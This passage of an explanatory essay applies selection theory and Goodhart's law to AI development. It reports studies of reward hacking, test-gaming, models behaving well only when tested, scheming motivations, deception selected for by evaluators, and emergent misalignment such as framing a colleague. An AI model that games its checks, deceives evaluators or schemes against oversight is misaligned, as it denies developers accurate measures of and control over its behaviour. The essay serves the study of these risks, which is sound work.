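| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.433 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 31% | 53% | 16% | 0.469 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 14% | 85% | 1% | 0.391 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0.318 | 1.19 |

By generation 3 the poor model is becoming rare, and the competition is increasingly between the honest model and the flattering one. The covariance turns negative. Average value falls below its starting level by generation 7 and tends to 0.3, while average fitness rises throughout.

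Early improvement doesn't show that the fourth condition holds, because removing bad systems can hide a bias in favour of mediocre systems over good ones. A developer who looked only at the first three generations would conclude that competition was improving its systems. In the long run, only the fittest variant matters, so fitness has to track what developers value among the fittest variants as well as on average.

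*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that developers need to validate proxies under the selection pressures those proxies will guide. In the example, developers would need to check fitness against value again among the models that remain in generation 3, because the positive correlation of about 0.29 among the original three models gave no sign of a problem.

#### What copying and newcomers add

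Suppose each successor in the first generation is worth 0.03 less than its predecessor, because the developer retrained it for speed and did not check its honesty. Selection adds 0.02 and transmission subtracts 0.03, so average value falls by 0.01. If instead the developer makes successors of the flattering model more honest, raising their value by 0.1, transmission adds 0.04, twice as much as selection, because 40% of all successors come from that model.

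The original equation requires every new variant to descend from an old one. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that allows for newcomers. If a tenth of the next generation consists of unrelated models with a value of 0.9, they raise the average value by about 0.047, and selection among the old models adds 0.018. So a developer can raise the average by introducing new models, even where competition does little to raise it.

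#### Traits that move together

The equation also explains how a trait that users like can become rarer. Suppose users favour honesty and charm, but charming models tend to be less honest. With average fitness at 1 and exact copying, the change in average honesty is

*b*ₕ Var(*h*) + *b*ₖ Cov(*h*, *k*),

where *h* is honesty, *k* is charm, and *b*ₕ and *b*ₖ are the amounts that one unit of each adds to fitness when the other stays the same. If both traits have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, and if *b*ₕ is 0.1 and *b*ₖ is 0.3, honesty changes by 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 per generation. Users prefer the more honest of two equally charming models, yet their choices make honesty decline. A survey in which users say that they value honesty is therefore poor evidence that the market selects for it.

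#### What the equation cannot do

Frank accepts that the Price equation is true by definition and defends it as a way of separating selection from everything else. Some biologists dismiss it as a tautology, and Frank reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. We can't use the equation to predict many generations ahead without assumptions about how fitness and value will change, which is why we could infer nothing about the tenth generation of the example from the first.

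The Price equation also applies to training. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to derive a formula that covers both natural selection and gradient descent. In training, the slope of the reward takes the place of the covariance. A single model can therefore drift from what its developer values, even without competing models.

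### Goodhart's law

Developers cannot measure value directly, so they select on a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind it in 2018, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also lists.

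- Regressional: the score combines value with error, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. An assistant may top a test partly because it happened to get questions that suited it.
- Extremal: score and value go together over the usual range but separate at the extremes. A polite assistant may be better than a rude one, while the politest of all never contradicts anybody.
- Causal: score and value are correlated, but raising the score does not raise value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.
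- Adversarial: the system manipulates the measure, for example by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

#### When stronger selection makes things worse

Suppose the value of a developer's candidates follows a standard normal distribution. A test measures value exactly, except that one candidate in a hundred, regardless of its value, exploits a loophole that adds 10 points to its score. The correlation between score and value is about 0.71, so the test looks good.

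| Candidates the developer keeps | Exploiters among them | Their average value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0 |
| Top 20% | 5% | 1.35 |
| Top 5% | 20% | 1.72 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 1.33 |
| Top 1% | 100% | 0 |

Moderate selection works well, but the top 1% of scorers are no better than candidates picked at random. If the developer keeps only the highest scorer, that candidate's value averages about 1.39 in a field of 10 but 1.09 in a field of 100, because the larger field is much more likely to contain an exploiter. So when the test is flawed, meeting the first two conditions more fully can lower the winner's value.

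How far this happens depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that selecting on a measure is more likely to backfire when the gap between the measure and the goal has a long tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. In that case, an extremely high score probably comes from a huge error.

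Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to value. They write the score as value plus error. If both are normally distributed and value varies more than the error, expected value keeps rising with the score. For instance, if value has a variance of 2 and an unrelated error has a variance of 1, expected value rises by two thirds of a point for each extra point of score. They call this case benign, although the correlation between score and value among the top scorers approaches zero, so the score becomes poor at ranking them.

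They also give an example in which the errors have a long tail and tend to be largest where value is lowest. Selecting for higher scores then drives expected value towards zero, the lowest possible level in that example. A developer might face something similar if the systems that are worst at a task gain most from cheating.

How well a proxy works also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that an agent with limited enough capabilities can do some good by pursuing a proxy, but that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. A proxy that worked for one generation of AI systems may therefore fail for a more capable one.

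But selecting on an imperfect proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a test which overstates every system's quality by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The 10-point error in the loophole example does damage because only some candidates get it.

### Systems that design their successors

AI systems may eventually design their own successors with little human help. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London modelled what selection would do in that case.

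He starts from Fisher's fundamental theorem. If we replace value with fitness in the Price equation and assume exact copying, the change in average fitness is the variance of fitness divided by its average. A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls. That is why it rose throughout the example with three models.

But an AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an infinite tree. Each program is a point on the tree, with branches to the successors it might design and a probability for each branch. The population never returns to an earlier design. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power a program's descendants get, but they do not control which successors it designs.

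#### Long-run success

In this model, a program's own fitness matters less in the long run than what its descendants achieve. Harris measures this with a lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows each generation. If *Z*(*t*) is the size of this line after *t* generations, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*t*)^(1/*t*), where the limit exists.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 0.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. A's line doubles in the first generation and then stays the same size. B's line halves in the first generation and then grows by 50% in each later one, so it overtakes A's in the fifth. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, and B's descendants eventually take over. A developer who judged the two programs by their first results would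 have wrongly chosen A.

A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because it already accounts for the best branch of descendants. When every program has a well-defined exponent, selection eventually reduces any branch with a lower exponent than the original program to a negligible share.

#### Why fitness need not rise

Average fitness can fall forever if every program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself. There are then no alternatives to select from, so people can only keep funding the latest design or stop.

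Harris shows that a condition called locking prevents this. Under locking, every program has at least some fixed probability *η* of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level that the tree allows, and nearly all programs end up close to it. Locking works because it keeps a good design in the population while other programs produce worse ones.

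A weaker condition requires only that each program has a probability of at least *η* of designing a successor as fit as itself. That guarantees a long-run growth factor of at least *η* times the highest reachable fitness. If *η* is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 10, the guaranteed growth factor is only 1, and average fitness can keep going up and down.

Locking may also fail when fitness has no upper limit. A new program can be so successful that it swamps all the earlier locked copies, even though most of its successors are useless. This can happen repeatedly, so a large share of the population may have very low fitness while the average grows enormously.

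#### High fitness and low value

Raising fitness as far as possible does not guarantee that the systems are good for people. Harris treats a program's usefulness to people, or utility, as uncertain but related to its fitness. He proves that average utility approaches the utility expected at the highest reachable fitness if locking holds, fitness has an upper limit, and expected utility is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness. That expected utility can be low. In the example with three models, the fittest one has a value of only 0.3.

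The proof also fails if utility has no lower limit, because a tiny share of terrible programs can then outweigh all the others. Suppose a normal program does 1 unit of good, and one program in a million does a billion units of harm. Average utility is then about −999. If the harm each such program does grows faster than their share shrinks, selection lowers the average even as it removes nearly all of them.

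#### Deception that pays

In another version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. A program passes on its capability and its methods of deception independently. Harris proves that, with locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts approach their maximum.

If capability can add at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 2, total fitness can reach 12 only when both are at their highest. Average fitness approaches 12, so the contribution from deception must approach 2, even though capability counts for five times as much.

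This result depends on deception raising fitness on average. Suppose deception adds 2 to fitness when it succeeds, but evaluators subtract 10 when they catch it. Deception then raises average fitness only if they catch it less than one time in six. The model also has no trade-off between the two parts, and Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, coalitions and the reuse of earlier designs in new ones. These simplifications limit what we can predict from the model, but the basic warning that selection favours deception when it adds to fitness and carries no penalty depends on few of them.

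### Whether objective tests would help

Harris tentatively suggests that people should use objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human judgement to decide which systems reproduce. A system can't raise its score by flattering a program that checks whether a calculation is correct. He acknowledges that systems could still exploit the test, which AI researchers call reward hacking, but argues that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving human evaluators.

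This is an advantage for tasks with checkable answers, but an objective test is still a proxy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that once developers optimise for a benchmark, for instance by training on data that contains its questions, the score increasingly reflects the optimisation. Even without such leaks, a fixed benchmark samples only some conditions, so a high score does not show how a system will behave when conditions change.

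Much of what developers want also has no simple objective test. A program can check a sum much more easily than it can check whether an assistant was right to express doubt or gave a grieving user good advice. If only computational tasks count toward fitness, selection does not directly favor those qualities. They will change along with whatever traits happen to correlate with skill at the tasks.

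Automated tests can also reward something close to deception. A system that recognises a test and behaves well only during it can pass without fooling any person. Selecting for the ability to find gaps in tests may also strengthen the ability to find gaps in human supervision, since the same skill may work for both.

Developers might do better to combine several tests. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest research into combining proxies more robustly. If 1% of candidates can exploit a loophole in one test and, independently, 1% can exploit a loophole in another, about one in 10,000 can exploit both. If the two tests have the same loophole, the second adds no protection against it. Human judgement can be one of the tests, because people may notice faults that an automated check misses, although they are easier to flatter.

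### Simulated selection for alignment

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated what happens when alignment tests determine which models reproduce. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief is called deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. For example, a model's belief that a user's risky investment is sound might please the evaluator and ruin the user. Since true value is value to the world, the results apply to what developers value only where developers want what is good for the world.

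In each generation, the simulation tests every model by activating some of its beliefs and averaging their effects on the score. Models with higher scores are more likely to supply the next generation. The parameter *β* sets how strongly the score affects a model's chance of doing so, and the correlation *ρ* sets how closely a belief's effect on the score matches its true value.

#### How good the test is

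In the simplest version, the two numbers follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and successors are exact copies. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π),

which gives 25% when *ρ* is 0, about 10% when it is 0.8 and none when it is 1.

The result depended largely on the correlation, *ρ*. When *ρ* was 0, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from an expected 25% to about 35%, and average true value ended at −0.03. When *ρ* was 1, there were no deceptive beliefs and average true value reached 0.40. Yet the final test scores were almost the same for every correlation, between about 0.39 and 0.43. A developer who saw only those scores could not have told a population with no deceptive beliefs from one in which about a third of the beliefs were deceptive.

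#### How deceptive beliefs spread

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters.

| Cluster | Average effect on score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deceptive | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The test cannot distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones, so selection favours both over neutral ones. Deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, and about 55% when it supplied half.

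These figures overstate the spread. The 10% covers only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% covers every belief with a positive effect on the score and a negative true value, including some from the other clusters. Some neutral beliefs, for instance, meet that definition from the start because their average value is just above zero.

#### How strong selection is

Selection strength had little effect on the outcome. In the simplest version, average true value ended between 0.17 and 0.23 for every setting of *β*, and the share of deceptive beliefs ended between 19% and 21%. Stronger selection mainly brought the population to its final state sooner. Without new variants, selection could act only on beliefs the first models already held.

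Random changes to beliefs gave selection more variation to act on. At the strongest selection setting, they raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not rise with it. With these changes, true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 at the weakest setting to −0.083 at the strongest.

In the loophole example, by contrast, stronger selection first helped and then did great harm. A few candidates in that example have enormous errors, while Eicher's beliefs include no comparable group. The small effect of *β* is therefore no reason to assume that stronger selection would be safe with a real test.

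#### What reduced deception

Eicher also compared each of several countermeasures with an unchanged baseline. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell by 0.060. When evaluators gradually became better at telling good beliefs from bad ones, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but the average score fell by 0.101. A company that competes on such scores might be reluctant to accept that loss.

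The best results came from combining updated tests, evaluators that improved and random changes to beliefs. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 percentage points and average true value rose by 0.122. Eicher also claims in his conclusion that the score improved, but the results show no significant change. He did not test the measures in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary.

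The simulation also assumes the hardest part of the solution. It improves the evaluators by raising the correlation between score and value, but a real developer would have to discover how to raise it.

The model is highly stylised, with lists of numbers in place of language models. Beliefs act independently, although in a real system one belief can change the effect of another. All the evaluators share the same criteria, and even a disastrous belief doesn't reduce a system's chances of being selected unless it lowers the score. Eicher's percentages show how selection can spread harmful traits that a test rewards, even when no system is trying to deceive anyone. Given these simplifications, they are not estimates of how deceptive real AI systems will become.

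## Selection within training

Eicher simulated many models competing to supply the next generation. A developer who trains a language model often has only one, but that model's possible responses can be seen as competing with each other. Suppose that when an assistant doesn't know something, it admits this 30% of the time and bluffs the other 70%. We can treat admitting and bluffing as variants with those shares of a population, and training as the process that changes the shares. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

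### How reinforcement learning changes the shares

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model's own responses instead of giving it correct ones to imitate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of GRPO into four steps.

1. Sample: the model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. Score: a program or another model gives each answer a reward. Suppose two answers pass and get 1, and six fail and get 0.
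3. Compare: the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a passing answer gets +1.73 and a failing one −0.58.
4. Update: the algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with positive numbers become more likely and answers with negative numbers less likely.

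The algorithm then repeats these steps with other questions. Because of step 3, an answer's success depends on the other answers in its group. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two rounds out of three. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that with eight answers, training can distinguish only nine levels of success.

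Biologists describe selection among types with the replicator equation,

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *f*ᵢ is its fitness and *f̄* is the average fitness. Types with above-average fitness spread. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) links this equation formally to reinforcement learning. For GRPO, Rad and colleagues derive a similar equation for the share *p* of wrong answers:

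d*p*/d*t* = −*η*(*J*/*σ*)*p*²(1 − *p*)².

Here *η* sets the size of the updates and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. *J* measures how well the checker works, as the fraction of right answers that pass minus the fraction of wrong answers that pass.

Suppose a checker passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. *J*, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6, and the share of wrong answers still falls towards zero, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If the checker passes 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, *J* is −0.1 and wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the rewards of a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, as it learned to write Python programs. The model's accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

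The squared terms make rare behaviours spread more slowly than a rare trait with a constant advantage would in a population of organisms. With a perfect checker, the log-odds of a right answer change about five times as fast when half the answers are right as when 1% are. When right answers are rare, training has few chances to reinforce them.

### Populations of whole systems

Developers also select among complete systems. In population-based training, they train several copies of a model side by side with different settings, then regularly replace the worst copies with altered versions of the best. Evolutionary search does the same with prompts or programs, as in the simulated market and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

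| Process | What competes | How a winner spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | One model's possible responses | Updates make the response more likely |
| Population-based training | Models that train in parallel | Its weights replace a loser's |
| Evolutionary search | Prompts or programs | Altered copies enter the next round |
| Choice of checkpoint | Saved states and whole training runs | Staff release it or build on it |

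Two runs of the same training recipe can differ enough that it matters which model a developer keeps. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained the open model Olmo 7B twice, changing only the random seed. In one test, each model had a chance to frame a human colleague for its own benefit. One did so 65% of the time and the other 39%. A developer with both models could discard the worse one, but only after a test revealed the difference.

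### Where updates differ from selection

An evolutionary search tries out changes and keeps those that work. A gradient update instead uses the scores to calculate how to adjust every weight at once, which is usually much faster.

Updates also have side effects that reproduction lacks. A fast rabbit that has many young doesn't change the colour of the rabbits around it. But a model's traits are correlated because all its responses come from the same weights, so rewarding one response to a coding question can change how the model talks about people.

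*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies such links in models that reward themselves without an answer key. These models often improve early in training and later collapse, and whether they do depends on how many problems they train on. Theories that treat each problem separately can't explain this dependence. In one setting, removing a component that the updates shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

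### Many variants, but closely related ones

The first condition requires many variants that really differ. A model could write an enormous number of different answers, but training can reinforce only those it produces. Suppose the right approach to a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one answer. With eight answers per round, a developer would need about 870 rounds for an even chance of seeing it. Rad and colleagues show that in their model an approach with a starting probability of zero never appears. This limit is less strict in real networks, because training on other problems may make the approach more likely.

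Training also reduces the initial variety in a model's outputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured the effective number of solutions that models used on problems with many correct ones, which gives little weight to solutions that rarely appear. Every frontier model in the study had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions, on problems with up to 355 correct solutions. In separate experiments with open-weight models, reinforcement learning substantially reduced the variety of solutions.

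Training can favor some correct solutions over others even when the reward treats them all alike. Under the replicator equation, two equally fit types keep the same ratio to each other, but in Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO, whichever correct solution starts out most common eventually crowds out the rest. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) shows that random differences between small samples can also accumulate over many updates until some correct approaches become rare. Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift.

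A developer can counteract this by storing one verified example of each kind of solution and rehearsing them all equally, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* proposes. The method improved both variety and accuracy in the paper's experiments.

### Fast removal that may be incomplete

The second condition holds better in training than in markets. Updates can make a behaviour rare within hours, and a developer can delete a bad checkpoint before anyone else has a copy. But a model may still be able to produce a behaviour that has become rare. Golechha and colleagues report that some of their models learned to cheat, stopped, and later learned to cheat again.

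Training also removes behaviour only in the situations it covers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two invented characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate both characters equally often, then applied reinforcement learning with A questions only, rewarding correct answers.

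Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built two characters into the model. Selection favoured one of them, Alice, for her behaviour on A questions, and the model came to act as Alice almost all the time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%. It also took on Alice's refusals on B questions, which were identical apart from the label, and its accuracy on those fell from 40% to zero. Because the characters were built for the experiment, the result shows that selecting for one behaviour can bring in a character's other behaviours, but not that this happens often.

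### Responses that help each other

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the sampled answers don't interact, so there is little room for coalition effects. These effects can arise when a model's own answers decide the reward, as in methods that reward whichever answer is most common. If 40% of a model's answers agree on a wrong result and 30% give the right one, the wrong result will usually win because the answers that share it count as votes for one another. As with type B in the earlier example, success depends on starting numbers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) also selects by majority vote, but adds a reward for novel reasoning to preserve variation.

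Agents that train together can also form coalitions. If the developer rewards both a coding agent and its tester whenever the code passes, training makes easy tests more likely, even if neither agent intends to cheat. Scoring the tester on the faults it finds would prevent this. Developers have more control over coalitions in training than in a market because they choose the rewards and communication channels, but the July 2026 break-in showed that isolation can fail.

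### Why different motivations can be equally fit

Rewards depend on what a model does, but developers also care about why it does it, since its motivation affects how it will behave in new situations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) provides a way to reason about these motivations. Mallen and Shlegeris define a cognitive pattern as any computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. Patterns gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads training to reinforce them. They use "motivation" to mean a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the system has feelings or a coherent long-term plan.

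Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a model that grades answers. If one of the tests is wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code will fail that test and lose reward. They describe three kinds of motivation that would earn the full reward.

| Motivation | What the system seeks | Possible behaviour after release |
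|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence over its own later behaviour | Keeps doing whatever gets rewarded |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that being released would help it reach | Tries to gain power |
| Kludge | A mixture of narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble training |

If all three behave identically in training, selecting on reward can't separate them. In the May 2026 follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen argues that this matters for interpreting cheating in current models. A model that cheats through a few narrow habits is unlikely to pursue very new strategies, but a capable model that seeks reward in general might.

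#### What else determines the outcome

Equal fitness doesn't make the three motivations equally likely. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on prior probabilities as well as new evidence. Their "priors" include every influence on a model's motivations except selection on behaviour. For example, models keep many habits from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. A single general aim may also use less of the network than many special rules, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers. But a schemer has to work out how each task serves its distant goal, so a preference for quick computation would make schemers less likely.

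As a rough illustration, suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of the motivation a developer intends over a cheating one, and each update multiplies the cheating one's odds by 1.01. After 100 updates, the odds still favor the intended motivation by about 37 to 1. After 500, they favor the cheating one by about 3 to 2. A flaw in the reward that is nearly harmless in a short training run can therefore decide the outcome of a longer one.

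Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that schemers may have a high prior probability because many different long-term goals lead to scheming. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound, because even a million possible goals can have a tiny combined probability.

#### How developers can change what is fit

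Developers can bring the reward closer to what they want, such as by fixing the faulty test. They can also change the instructions to match the reward. In inoculation prompting, a developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so a model that exploits them is still following instructions.

Developers can also test models in ways that don't affect the training reward, and release only those that pass. In one such test, developers openly offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, which exposes it. A schemer that is trying to get released has a reason to decline, so the test may favour schemers over reward-seekers. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a good result harder to trust.

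How much a test helps depends on how often training produces misaligned models. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten misaligned models and passes every aligned one. If a fifth of the developer's training runs produce misaligned models, about 2% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If four fifths do, about 29% will be.

#### Reflection and learning after release

The most serious objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own aims may revise them for reasons that reward did not select for. Oliver Habryka raised this objection in the comments, and the follow-up concedes that reflection might even be the main cause of AI motivations. Humans are a precedent, since many of their aims come from culture rather than from selection on their ancestors' behaviour.

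Another reader asked what happens if a system keeps learning after its release. Mallen and Shlegeris answer that one can choose a particular moment and trace everything that could give a motivation influence by then. This keeps the model consistent but makes predictions harder, because users, stored memories and other copies of the system could all affect the result. The model is therefore most useful for systems with limited memory and weights that stay fixed after training.

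### What training has selected in practice

The fourth condition is the weakest in training, because models often exploit the reward instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures this reward hacking with an arithmetic task in which a model can solve the problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The proxy is passing the check and the true goal is correct arithmetic, so researchers can see exactly when a model achieves one without the other.

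A checker can score well early in training and still select for cheating. Suppose it passes 90% of honest answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and every answer that uses an exploit. If 30% of answers are honest and only 0.1% use the exploit, *J*, the pass rate for honest answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones, starts at about 0.8. But Barzdukas and colleagues prove, for a model that mixes fixed behaviours, that long enough training drives out every behaviour that earns less than the highest average reward, including the honest one here. As exploits replace the other wrong answers, *J* falls to −0.1. A developer who measured the checker only at the start would miss this. In practice, training may stop first, or the model may never try the exploit.

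#### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in some of the company's coding environments and let them exploit the tests. According to Golechha and colleagues, models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four open models. When prompts described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings, despite instructions not to. When the models instead learned about the exploits from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. Their average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, mostly because of the test about framing a colleague.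 The increase was clear for the larger Olmo model but less so for the smaller one, which also became slightly worse in a control run without exploits.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) found almost no wider misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the exploits themselves. Both learned to cheat and often did so on new tasks. GPT-OSS frequently wrote "let's cheat" before it began. Yet misalignment scores on the six tests from Anthropic's study stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

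Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to seek reward. When the first exploit failed on an unfamiliar task, the models often didn't look for another. The researchers also suggest that synthetic documents may lead a model to associate cheating with a malicious character. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found wider misalignment in models that had seen no such documents.

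Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and prompts that hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment scores rose as they cheated more, while the scores of models that never learned to cheat did not rise. The three studies used different models, tasks and hints, so we can't yet tell which difference matters most. They show that reward hacking can spread to other behaviour but doesn't always.

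#### Attempts to correct it

Forbidding models to cheat is not enough if the reward still favours cheating. Midway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov began telling their models in strong terms never to cheat. Rewards dropped briefly, then recovered as the models went back to cheating.

Better grading helps more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models on medical and scientific questions, using other models to grade the answers against written criteria. With weak graders, scores rose a great deal, but stronger graders did not confirm the gains. Training with stronger graders substantially reduced exploitation of the grader but did not end it, and even good grading failed when the criteria left out important faults.

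The choice of tasks also affects which behaviors training selects for. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes training environments with no user to report to. A model that gets stuck and says so can never earn a reward there, so training reinforces only persistence, including attempts to fool the grader. A developer who wants honest reports of failure has to build tasks in which those reports can earn a reward.

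Other methods act on the updates or the rewards. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted weight updates to directions seen in training runs without cheating, which delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematical tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties for detected cheating with inoculation prompting in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole. But penalties apply only to cheating that the developer detects, so subtler forms may still spread.

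Inoculation prompting aims to break the link between cheating during training and other bad behaviour, without stopping the cheating itself. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that trained with such a prompt still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models cheated almost every time while an instruction pointed to the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. But the method is not fully reliable. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from it in their models, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it.

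Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A developer who selected for a favourable view of reward hacking would therefore have chosen the more misaligned model. The experiment covered only one model and one set of tasks, and far more documents might have worked better.

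## Selection by users and buyers after deployment

Once a developer releases a model, users and buyers take over part of the selection. They rate answers, keep using the model or stop, and renew or cancel subscriptions. The developer runs more copies of the models people choose, and rivals imitate whatever sells. The developer also spends the revenue on successors, which it trains partly on what users liked.

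OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes part of how users' choices select between models. Before releasing a new version of a model, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Ratings can also serve as a reward in training. ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning, so users were mostly selecting for something other than what those tests measured.

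### What the price of an answer selects for

In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, fines for wrong answers raised accuracy to 94% and token charges lowered it to 10%. The payment rules explain why the pressure was so strong. With fines, an agent whose accuracy is *a* earns on average

100 − 500(1 − *a*)

units per round, so it breaks even at an accuracy of 80%. An agent at 37%, the average in the first round, loses 215 units a round and uses up its starting balance of 1,000 in about five rounds.

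With token charges, an agent that writes *L* tokens earns 100 − *L*. The average agent wrote 309 tokens in the first round and 160 in the last. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Accuracy fell because it was correlated with length. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82, so differences in length statistically account for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was almost as high (0.78) in the condition without payments, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than the market.

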